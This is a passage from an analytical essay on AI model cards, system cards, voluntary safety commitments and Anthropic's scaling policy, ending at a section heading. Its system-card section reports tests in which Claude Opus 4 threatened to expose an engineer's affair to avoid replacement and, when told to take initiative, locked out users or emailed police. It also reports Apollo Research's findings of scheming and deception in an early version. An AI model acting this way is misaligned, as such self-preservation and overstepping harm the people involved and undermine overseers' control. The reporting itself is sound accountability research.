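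Two further counts from 2026 appear to contradict each other. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 cards of popular models and found explicit material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examined machine-readable inventories of what a model consists of, covering about 97,900 models. It found limitations in 16.7%, safety risks in 9.8% and intended use in none. Some of these developers probably did describe an intended use, but in ordinary prose that the software could not match to a field. If so, a person can still find the information in a single card, but a regulator could not easily search or compare thousands of them. The 16.7% is close to the 17.4% that Liang and colleagues found for 2022, but the two studies used different methods and samples, so this is only weak evidence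 that nothing changed.

### Forty-three requirements and ten cards

These counts of which sections developers complete can't identify topics missing from the form. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) starts from what ethicists and officials think developers should disclose. It compiles 43 ethical requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards, and groups them under four headings: reliability, transparency, empowerment and beneficence.

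Coverage of the 43 requirements fell at each step from principle to practice. A European Commission checklist from 2020 covered 34, and the form that Mitchell and colleagues designed covered 20. Five completed cards that earlier studies had praised together covered 13, and five from models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025 together covered 11. Nearly all ten cards gave intended uses, and all linked to further documentation. Only one reported an audit, and none explained how a person harmed by the model could contest its output or make a liability claim.

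This comparison is demanding because the 43 requirements are a compilation, not a legal standard, and at least one comes from a single guideline. Ten cards are also a small sample, although half came from a list of good examples, which should have raised the score. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may see cards merely as marketing, presenting a model's abilities and acknowledging risks superficially. This fits the download experiment, but they did not interview developers about their motives.

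Puhlfürß and colleagues call model cards "central boundary objects between model developers and users". This use of the term meets Star's requirement of shared work better than most, because the engineer who puts a model into a product needs information from the engineer who built it. But both are engineers, often using the same site and vocabulary. An official who reads the card to decide whether a company has obeyed the law has a different job, and a card that engineers find adequate may be of little use for it.

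Officials now have more reason to read model cards. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, with some exemptions for open-source models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those who do not comply. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than four million cards on Hugging Face, along with discussions and change records, and found just over 1,500 references to the Act. In the cards, some developers claimed to comply, some wrote that the Act did not apply to them, and others assigned responsibility to whoever used the model. Few explained how they complied. The low numbers are unsurprising, because the researchers collected the data within two months of the first possible fines and the Act's duties do not cover every model on the site. Still, these developers used their cards to allocate responsibility,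 much as a supplier can with the intended-use section.

### Nineteen readers outside the industry

The people who might hold developers to account had noticed this earlier. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 of them between July and October 2023. Thirteen worked in civil society and six in law or regulation, and all had experience informing AI policy.

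In each hour-long session, participants first imagined a "magic paper" and named the questions about a model that an ideal document would answer. They then chose a type of real document and thought aloud while reading a completed example. The choices were Google's model cards and data cards, Microsoft's datasheets and transparency notes, and Meta's system cards, which explain products such as the Instagram feed. Finally, the researchers gave participants hypothetical scenarios and asked what other designs or procedures might make companies accountable.

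The participants considered the documents valuable, but Kawakami and colleagues grouped their concerns into four barriers. The first was that companies put the people affected by AI second. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) similarly reports that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. Some participants thought accuracy figures did not address what mattered. One civil-society researcher, discussing harms from face recognition, said, "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." A lawyer complained that a face recognition card separated the model from its uses, where the harm happens. Another participant, reading about the Instagram feed, wanted the full list of rules for choosing posts and suspected that Meta had picked a harmless one as its example.

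The second barrier was selective publication. Participants expected companies to publish documents for well-developed, low-risk models and keep quiet about those that most needed outside scrutiny. They recognised that companies had reasons for this. Writing down a harmful use shows that the company knew about it, which worries its lawyers, and American campaigners often shame companies in public. Several participants therefore wanted safe ways for companies to share documents on unfinished models. They also wanted to know who had defined the problem a model was meant to solve and how much its data labellers had been paid.

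The third was too much faith in transparency. One researcher said that politicians and campaigners ask for transparency because it annoys the fewest people, and that it is often unclear what anyone does with the information. The same researcher admitted to caring less about a harm once it was documented. Another participant, reading Microsoft's note on software that detects sentiment in text, thought the stated limitations were so serious that disclosing them could not justify selling the product.

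The fourth was that companies shift responsibility to users. Microsoft's transparency notes explain the choices that "system owners" can make and how these affect performance. Two participants took this to mean that the customer would be to blame if something went wrong, though an engineer might well read it as ordinary technical advice. One of the participants would have preferred Microsoft to explain its own choices and how they restricted what a customer could do.

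The study has several limitations. Sixteen of the 19 participants were in the United States. The researchers did the work at Microsoft, which had produced two of the five kinds of document, and some people refused to take part for that reason. Kawakami and colleagues think their sample may therefore lean towards people who are optimistic about industry efforts, which makes the amount of criticism more striking. The study records what participants believed about companies' motives, but cannot show whether they were right. The participants were also professionals speaking on behalf of people affected by AI, who did not take part themselves.

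### Better forms or more power

Puhlfürß and colleagues want cards to become standardized requirements documents. Developers would have to consider a more detailed set of topics, software could read the answers, and auditors could use the list of requirements to check for gaps. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) had already proposed building European legal requirements into cards so that they could support certification.

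Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, including Margaret Mitchell, argue in *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* that documentation should be mandatory for anyone who creates, uses or sells an AI system. They want documents to be comparable, legible, actionable and robust (kept up to date), and they admit that these aims conflict. Comparable documents need the same entries, but different models need different tests. For a model that looks for cancer in scans, the worst error is a missed case, while for a spam filter, losing a genuine email can be as bad as letting spam through. Chmielinski and colleagues recommend a common core of information, including intended use, and different versions for different audiences. If the versions were fully separate, however, an engineer and a regulator would no longer be reading the same document, and someone would have to make sure the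 versions agreed.

They also write that documentation is "necessary but not sufficient for accountability". The participants in the Kawakami study would agree, and many of them wanted measures "with teeth". The two groups disagree about how much a better form can achieve before anyone has the power to act on it.

The best survey of the evidence is *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties organisation. It reviews 37 proposed documentation methods, only eight of which came with empirical evidence, and 21 empirical studies. It too describes documentation as a possible boundary object, for example between developers and compliance staff. The studies' results were mixed. In one experiment with 23 practitioners, those given documentation about a dataset were more likely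 to notice ethical problems unprompted, but practitioners struggled to plan what to do about the problems with or without it. In another study, many non-technical readers could not identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation.

Winecoff and Bogen also found that staff who recognise a risk may be unable to change their employer's goals or deadlines. An ethnographer found that employees at one company knew racial identity was complicated, but the company still recorded it in a few mutually exclusive categories because business demands came first. Standardization could help if tied to a procedure. Winecoff and Bogen give the example of an answer in a fixed field that automatically triggers a review, though they warn that such systems can oversimplify some risks and overlook others.

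Chae and colleagues argue that developers need to combine a card with a use policy and a licence that makes the policy binding, because a card can inform people but cannot set rules or divide responsibility between a developer and its users. Only 21.2% of the 500 popular models had a use policy in their documentation. Alibaba has published one for its Qwen models but does not mention it in the cards, and it releases most of these models under a standard open-source licence that lets people use them for almost anything. A developer in this position could write "not for surveillance" under intended use but would have few legal means of stopping anyone who ignored it. Even with a binding licence, a company often cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded.

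On cards alone, the sceptics have the stronger argument. Mitchell and colleagues included a section for limitations from the start, but most developers left it out. Adding more headings would probably produce more gaps unless somebody had the power to object to them. Hugging Face offers a rough test of whether a requirement helps. Besides models, it hosts demonstration applications called Spaces, which cannot run without a card because the file contains their settings. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found cards for 99.5% of Spaces, compared with 66.4% of models. A requirement can evidently get people to supply a file, but a Space's file need contain little more than technical settings. The same researchers suggest that the platform provide templates and automated checks for compliance with the AI Act. Such checks could detect an empty limitations section, but a person with access to the model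 would have to verify what a completed section said.

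## System cards: one release document and its several readers

Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card for models that other people would build on. Large developers now often sell access to models they run themselves, and for these they usually publish the longer system card. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card of some 60 pages and named the model card as one of its inspirations. More than 50 outside experts had tried to get harmful answers from the model, and OpenAI described what they found before and after it added safeguards. Journalists focused on one test, in which GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight and persuaded a worker on an online job site to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

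In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, training data or the computing power it had used, citing competition and safety. The model card proposed by Mitchell and colleagues had a section for model details and another for training data. Developers have mostly followed OpenAI's pattern, describing their tests at length but saying little about how they built the model.

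### The blackmail test

The best-known example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out on his weblog that it is 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of the card for Anthropic's previous model. For the first time, Anthropic included a detailed alignment assessment, which tests whether the model behaves in harmful ways its developer did not intend.

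In one group of tests, Anthropic's staff told Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Claude Opus 4's values, and more often when they implied that the new system's values were different. Earlier Claude models had also tried blackmail, but less often.

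Anthropic explained that it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic described such extreme actions as rare and difficult to elicit, though more common than in earlier models, and wrote that the model almost never tried to hide them. Overall, Anthropic found concerning behaviour "along many dimensions" but did not believe this was a major new risk.

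"Rare" and "84%" can both be right, because the 84% is the share of runs within a scenario that Anthropic built to produce the behaviour, while "rare" refers to all the situations it tried. Neither shows how often a model used in a real company would face such a choice, which matters most to someone deciding whether to worry. Anthropic's three paragraphs on the test also omit the number of runs, the rates for earlier models and the full instructions, so an outsider could not repeat the test from the card.

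### Journalists, engineers and testers

Many journalists led with the blackmail. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune's *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* that the model often turned to blackmail in a test with a fictional scenario. The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84% figure without the test conditions. Fortune (2025) concluded that the model was capable of unethical strategic reasoning when testers gave it survival-like objectives and denied it ethical options, which is about as much as the test can support.

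Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) linked the test to another part of the card. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its Level 3 safeguards, the third of four levels in its safety framework, and Axios took this to mean that the model posed "significantly higher risk". Axios explained that the level mainly concerned weapons. But Anthropic had written that it applied the safeguards as a precaution, because it had not determined whether the model had passed the capability threshold for Level 3 and could not rule it out. News stories can easily miss that stronger safeguards may reflect a developer's uncertainty about a model rather than a finding that it is dangerous.

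Engineers building on Claude Opus 4 had more use for a different finding. When testers put the model in a scenario where its users were doing something seriously wrong, let it run commands on a computer and told it something like "take initiative", it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking the users out or emailing journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that the model might act this way on incomplete or misleading information, and advised customers to be careful with such instructions, which an engineer could do the same day by changing a line in a prompt.

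Before the card existed, Anthropic had hired Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found high rates of scheming and deception, and therefore advised against deploying this version, either inside or outside Anthropic. Anthropic printed the advice in the card. It attributed most of Apollo's findings to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which it then reduced with further training. It also noted that in most of the tests, Apollo had told the model to pursue a goal at any cost. Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model, and relied on similar tests of its own to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market.

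Apollo could judge the model but had no power over its release. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety framework, decided which safeguards the model needed. Readers of the card could learn that an outside tester had objected, more than most companies had told them, but they had to take Anthropic's word that the objection no longer applied.

The blackmail scenario also led to further research, which Anthropic later published as *Agentic Misalignment*. According to Willison, the paper detailed tests on 16 models and emphasised that the problem was not unique to Anthropic's models. This conclusion suited Anthropic, whose model had received all the bad publicity. It was also more informative than the original result, because in the card Anthropic had compared Claude's rate of blackmail only with earlier Claude models' rates.

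Nobody had to decide which of these readings was right. The engineers could change their prompts without agreeing with the journalists about how alarming the test was. By Star's standard, the system card had interpretive flexibility but was not much of a boundary object between these two groups, because they had no shared work. Apollo and Anthropic did have shared work, and they were also the ones who disagreed on a point that mattered for the release, which Anthropic settled itself. The visible consequences for Anthropic were some embarrassing headlines and a larger study it chose to run.

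### The cards of September 2026

By 2026, system cards were longer still and described more complicated release decisions. The card for Claude Fable 5, published in June, was 319 pages long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers two configurations of a single model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards.

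Anthropic had justified the general release of Claude Opus 4 by adding safeguards against a danger it could not rule out. With the 2026 models, it could give most customers a restricted version, so it did not have to argue that the unrestricted abilities were safe for everyone. Readers therefore have to check which configuration a test result describes, because an alarming cybersecurity score may refer to something Fable users cannot get the model to do.

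Anthropic still withholds much the same information. In 2025 it described Claude Opus 4's training data as a "proprietary mix" of public, purchased and internally generated material. Willison called this the expected vague description. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days after Anthropic's. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as OpenAI's first with critical cybersecurity capability and reports a staged release, first to customers in a special programme and a select group, then to the general public. OpenAI also published a shorter safety overview with a numbered list of its main claims. One is that the model is significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios than its predecessor,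 GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI refers readers to the full card for more information. A busy customer might well read only the overview, but a comparison with OpenAI's own previous model can't help them choose between OpenAI and a competitor.

On 9 September, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised the section on alignment. It clarified which tests it had built after training the model, and expanded the limitations to say that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. People who read the card on the day of release, when most of the news coverage appears, did not have this fuller warning.

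Anthropic revises its cards too. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists corrections made two days after publication, including changes to American spelling and fixes to several charts that had named the wrong model. In September 2025, more than three months after releasing the card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic corrected one test's results in it, although it had printed the right numbers in another card in August. Keeping a public log is good practice, but different readers may have used different versions of a card under the same title, and a regulator or court would first have to establish which version it was judging.

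### What the companies promised at Seoul

In 2025, British lawmakers complained about a missing card, citing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, accepted these commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The British and South Korean governments announced the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces.

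The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, including before deployment, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If they could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it. They also committed to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.

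Two of the eight numbered paragraphs deal with outsiders. In paragraph VII, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal more business secrets than the benefit to society justifies. They should still share details too sensitive to publish with trusted parties, such as their home governments, where appropriate. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and other outsiders are involved in assessing their models.

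The text defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". It does not define deployment, set a deadline for a safety report after a release, or mention model cards or system cards by name. It also does not give any body the job of deciding whether a company has kept its promises.

*Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists two similar promises Google had made before. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies pledged to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art. The reports were to include safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. In October 2023, Google also accepted a voluntary code from the G7 group of large economies, which calls for public reporting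 to contribute to accountability.

### Google's "experimental" model

TIME and PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by a group campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development, supply most of the dates for what happened next:

- On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model without a safety report. Within days, it had made the model available to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.
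- On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was experimental.
- On 16 April, 22 days after the first release, Google published a card with a brief section on safety tests. By then it was calling the model a "preview".
- On 28 April, it updated the card with a 17-page document. Google reported significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

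Doshi said that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that an experimental release allowed the company to make a model available in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the full launch, when it would publish the card. This is a reasonable way to develop software, and Google had used the category before. According to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's list of its cards, Gemini 2.0 Pro was released only as an experimental model. But the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was hardly limited. TIME reported that Google had announced on social media that it wanted to get its most intelligent model into more people's hands "asap".

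Outsiders could not tell from the April card what the delay meant. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called the card "meager". He said Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or might have finished them but adopted a policy of publishing the results only when a model reached all users. Google told the reporters that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate" and that it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family.

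On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. The online version, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), now has 63 signatories from more than ten parties, including a former defence secretary and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". They relied mainly on paragraph VIII, because Google had refused to tell journalists whether government agencies had tested the model. They also rejected the word "experimental", arguing that Google had deployed a frontier system "in every meaningful sense" if anyone on the internet could use it.

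The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to state which agencies and other outsiders were testing each model and when.

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google DeepMind's reply that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the release on 25 March, although most people would take the statement to mean that the institute had examined the model before release. Google also named three other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

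In April, the parliamentarians had the better case on paragraph VIII, because a company that refuses to answer a direct question about outside testing is not explaining it. Their case was weaker by the time the letter appeared in the press, because the paragraph has no deadline and Google did eventually give an explanation, to a magazine five months after the release. Google had more discretion under paragraph I, which concerns testing before deployment. Companies are asked to consider outside results only "as appropriate", and even PauseAI claimed only that Google had violated the paragraph's spirit. Google is also American, so its "home government" under the commitments is the United States, and the commitments did not specifically oblige it to send its models to the British institute.

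PauseAI's volunteers had gathered signatures for the letter by emailing politicians; it did not come from a parliamentary committee with powers to summon witnesses. In Bovens's terms, the signatories questioned Google and passed judgement, but they could not impose a consequence beyond bad publicity. The British government might have acted, since Peter Kyle, the technology minister, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would require leading companies to share safety tests. But by February 2025, according to TIME, the government had delayed its plans for regulation, partly to align more closely with the Trump administration. Google answered the letter and kept its own definition of deployment.

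### OpenAI's "not a frontier model"

In April 2025, while Google was facing these questions, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report for it. OpenAI explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored higher on many benchmarks. It released those two models the same week, with a system card.

The definition agreed at Seoul gives this argument some support. If a frontier model has to match or exceed the most advanced models, then one that is less capable than others from the same developer might not qualify. There is also a practical case for it. A company that has just assessed a more capable model may learn little about new dangers from assessing a weaker one, and a full card takes many people weeks to prepare.

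Outsiders could not check the premise. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which it would have withheld the model. It was unknown whether GPT-4.1 was above that level, and OpenAI did not plan to publish a report that would show whether it was. In addition, benchmarks measure useful skills, such as coding, and a model could rank second on those while being easier to talk into giving harmful answers.

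"Frontier" is a comparative word, so its meaning changes with every release. A model might fall behind the frontier within days without any change in what it can do for a criminal. A fixed level of ability, such as a capability threshold, would avoid this problem, but a company would still have to test each new model to see whether it reached the threshold.

OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as the first version of Google's card. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had still not published a safety report for it at the end of August. But Google and OpenAI had each given a reason that depended on the company's own interpretation of a word.

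### Counting what developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by writing its own definitions. The index, the third since 2023, scores companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern what happens afterwards, including who uses it and how the company enforces its rules. The index measures how much a company discloses, whereas the ratings of safety frameworks assess how good the company's policies are.

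Several indicators would have settled the arguments of 2025. One is whether the developer evaluated the model's risks before release and disclosed the results at release. Another is whether it named the outsiders who evaluated the model before deployment. A third is whether it provided the code and prompts needed to reproduce the risk evaluations. Anthropic's account of the blackmail test did not include either.

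The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13, seven of which submitted their own transparency reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team collected the information itself, using AI agents to search for it and checking every item by hand.

The average score was just under 41 out of 100. It had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The companies fell into three groups:

| Group | Companies | Average score |
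|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the index's highest score ever, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Compared with 2024, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

Part of this fall comes from stricter criteria. The researchers replaced the old indicators for 2025, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's website, explains that they raised the bar for several of them. A company could therefore publish the same information as in 2024 and still lose points. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, though among the top scorers, stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, which it had revealed in 2024. Scores also reflect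 effort, since companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. A high score does not mean that a company's models are safe, or even that its disclosures are true.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. They tended to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, which matters because a model can score well on questions it saw in training.

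Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. They are the five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more information before they buy.

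### Would strict rules make cards less candid?

Developers might write less in their cards if a law prescribed when a card must appear and what it must contain, which is an obvious remedy after Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. The Seoul commitments did not require Anthropic to describe the blackmail test or to print Apollo's advice against deploying the early version. Anthropic did both, and the press wrote about blackmail for days. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, so reporters had nothing comparable to quote. Anthropic's lawyers would have had good reason to remove the blackmail test and Apollo's advice if a regulator could also have fined the company for what it disclosed.

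Participants in the Kawakami study had already mentioned this worry among company lawyers. Critics have since used OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex to accuse the company of breaking California law. A prescribed form can also leave no room for unexpected findings. Anthropic called its alignment assessment a pilot and expected later versions to look quite different. A regulator who had drawn up the headings a year earlier would probably not have thought of blackmail, and a company that filled in only the required fields would have had nowhere to report it.

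One objection is that readers cannot compare what each company chooses to reveal. Someone who read in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs had no equivalent figure for its competitors, and might have concluded that Claude was unusually dangerous. Anthropic's later tests on 16 models suggested otherwise, but readers had to wait for Anthropic to run them. The index shows that companies also choose which topics to be candid about. They write at length about tests they have designed but very little about training data, which copyright holders and independent researchers want to know more about.

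There is little evidence on whether rules reduce candour. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than non-signatories, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. This counts slightly against the worry, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

The worry about candour seems justified for exploratory findings and for a company's own doubts, such as Anthropic's admission that it could not rule out Level 3 risks, but it is much weaker for plain facts. If a rule required every card to give the date of first public access, the names of outside testers, the dates on which they received the model and the number of runs behind each percentage, a company would have little room to become vaguer. These entries would work like the date and county on Grinnell's labels,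 and they are close to what the parliamentarians asked of Google. Under such a rule, Google would have had to state in the card that the AI Security Institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did.

Companies could then keep the rest of the card as free prose, perhaps with some protection from penalties for problems they report voluntarily. But somebody other than the company would have to define "public access" and "frontier", or companies would again claim the exemptions that Google and OpenAI did. A company that has to name its outside testers could also decide to have none, which the words "if at all" in paragraph VIII would allow.

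## Anthropic's scaling policy: commitment or statement of intent

A safety framework, unlike a system card, comes before the decisions it concerns, so outsiders can later check whether the developer did what it said. Anthropic published one of the earliest frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It has revised the policy eight times since, and in December 2026 Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current. The comparison is straightforward only if the wording stays the same and readers agree on what kind of statement it is. Some readers took Anthropic's policy as a promise, others as a statement of the company's current intentions.

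### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, which it called AI Safety Levels. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, summarises the central commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that in October 2024 the company still described this as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

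Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, version 2.2, tied safeguards to capability thresholds. Staff tested whether a new model's abilities were far enough below every threshold. If they were, Anthropic could store and deploy the model under the existing Level 2 safeguards. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic first had to put the Level 3 safeguards in place and check that the model did not need anything stronger. If the required Level 3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". This wording allowed temporary measures short of a pause, and Anthropic would judge which risks were acceptable.

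Anthropic could also change the policy itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) states, "We have always intended for our RSP to be a living document." The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors and have no financial stake in it. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.

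### Lapses and revisions

Anthropic began to use this freedom within about a year. In a public log of the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of the first version, and what it did about each in version 2.0:

- Staff finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic extended the interval to six months.
- Staff replaced the placeholder tests of a model's autonomy without amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required. Anthropic removed the ambiguity.
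- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several answers. Anthropic began to track these gaps.
- In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to leave the required sixfold margin of scale before a model became dangerous. Anthropic replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

Anthropic considered the risk minimal in all four cases and concluded that its policies needed "more flexibility". Each of its reasons is sensible on its own, since hurried tests tend to be worse and its methods could not predict a sixfold margin with any confidence. But in two of the four cases, the company responded to a missed requirement by relaxing it, without needing anyone outside the company to agree.

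Two revisions in 2025 followed a similar pattern. In March, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. On 14 May, it stopped requiring Level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with Level 3 safeguards. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through people tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. Even if this argument is correct, Anthropic made the standard easier to meet just before it had to meet it.

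### What version 3.0 changed

By early 2026, Anthropic was finding its threshold for automating AI research hard to apply. On 10 February, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the necessary assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Because of these doubts, it had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by each new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published a report on Opus 4.6 the same day and replaced its whole scaling policy two weeks later.

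In version 3.0, Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall short. The core of the policy is now a table of capability thresholds, the company's own plans at each one, and recommendations for the whole industry. The plans and recommendations differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, full logs of its AI development and regular tests of its models' behaviour. The industry-wide recommendation is much harder to satisfy, because it says a developer should make a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

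An appendix still contains two conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a model as capable as its own, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor at this level can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Anthropic has not promised to delay if several companies have similarly capable models and one of them is careless. In April, it added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances.

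Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of document. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets itself goals that it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports the outcome of one goal, set in February 2026, which was to develop an internal method for finding ways past its filters against chemical and biological weapons by January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders whom Anthropic rewards for finding such weaknesses. In October, Anthropic reported that an automated system had achieved this, after a comparison with outsiders' findings on its biological weapons filters between April and September. The goal was more than a vague aspiration because it had a deadline and a test that Anthropic could have failed, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

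The other new document is the risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers the threats, the models' abilities and the safeguards together, and must explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic must also report noteworthy departures from the practices it described in the previous report. It disclosed one such departure in the August 2026 report. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the filters had been missing for 11 months, and that Anthropic downgraded its verdict from February.

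Anthropic aims to have outside experts review these reports, but it must do so in only two cases. The first is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review, a power it gained in April 2026. The second is when a report covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that readers could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable and, through its executives, board or trust, whether the redactions are that serious.

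### Anthropic's reasons

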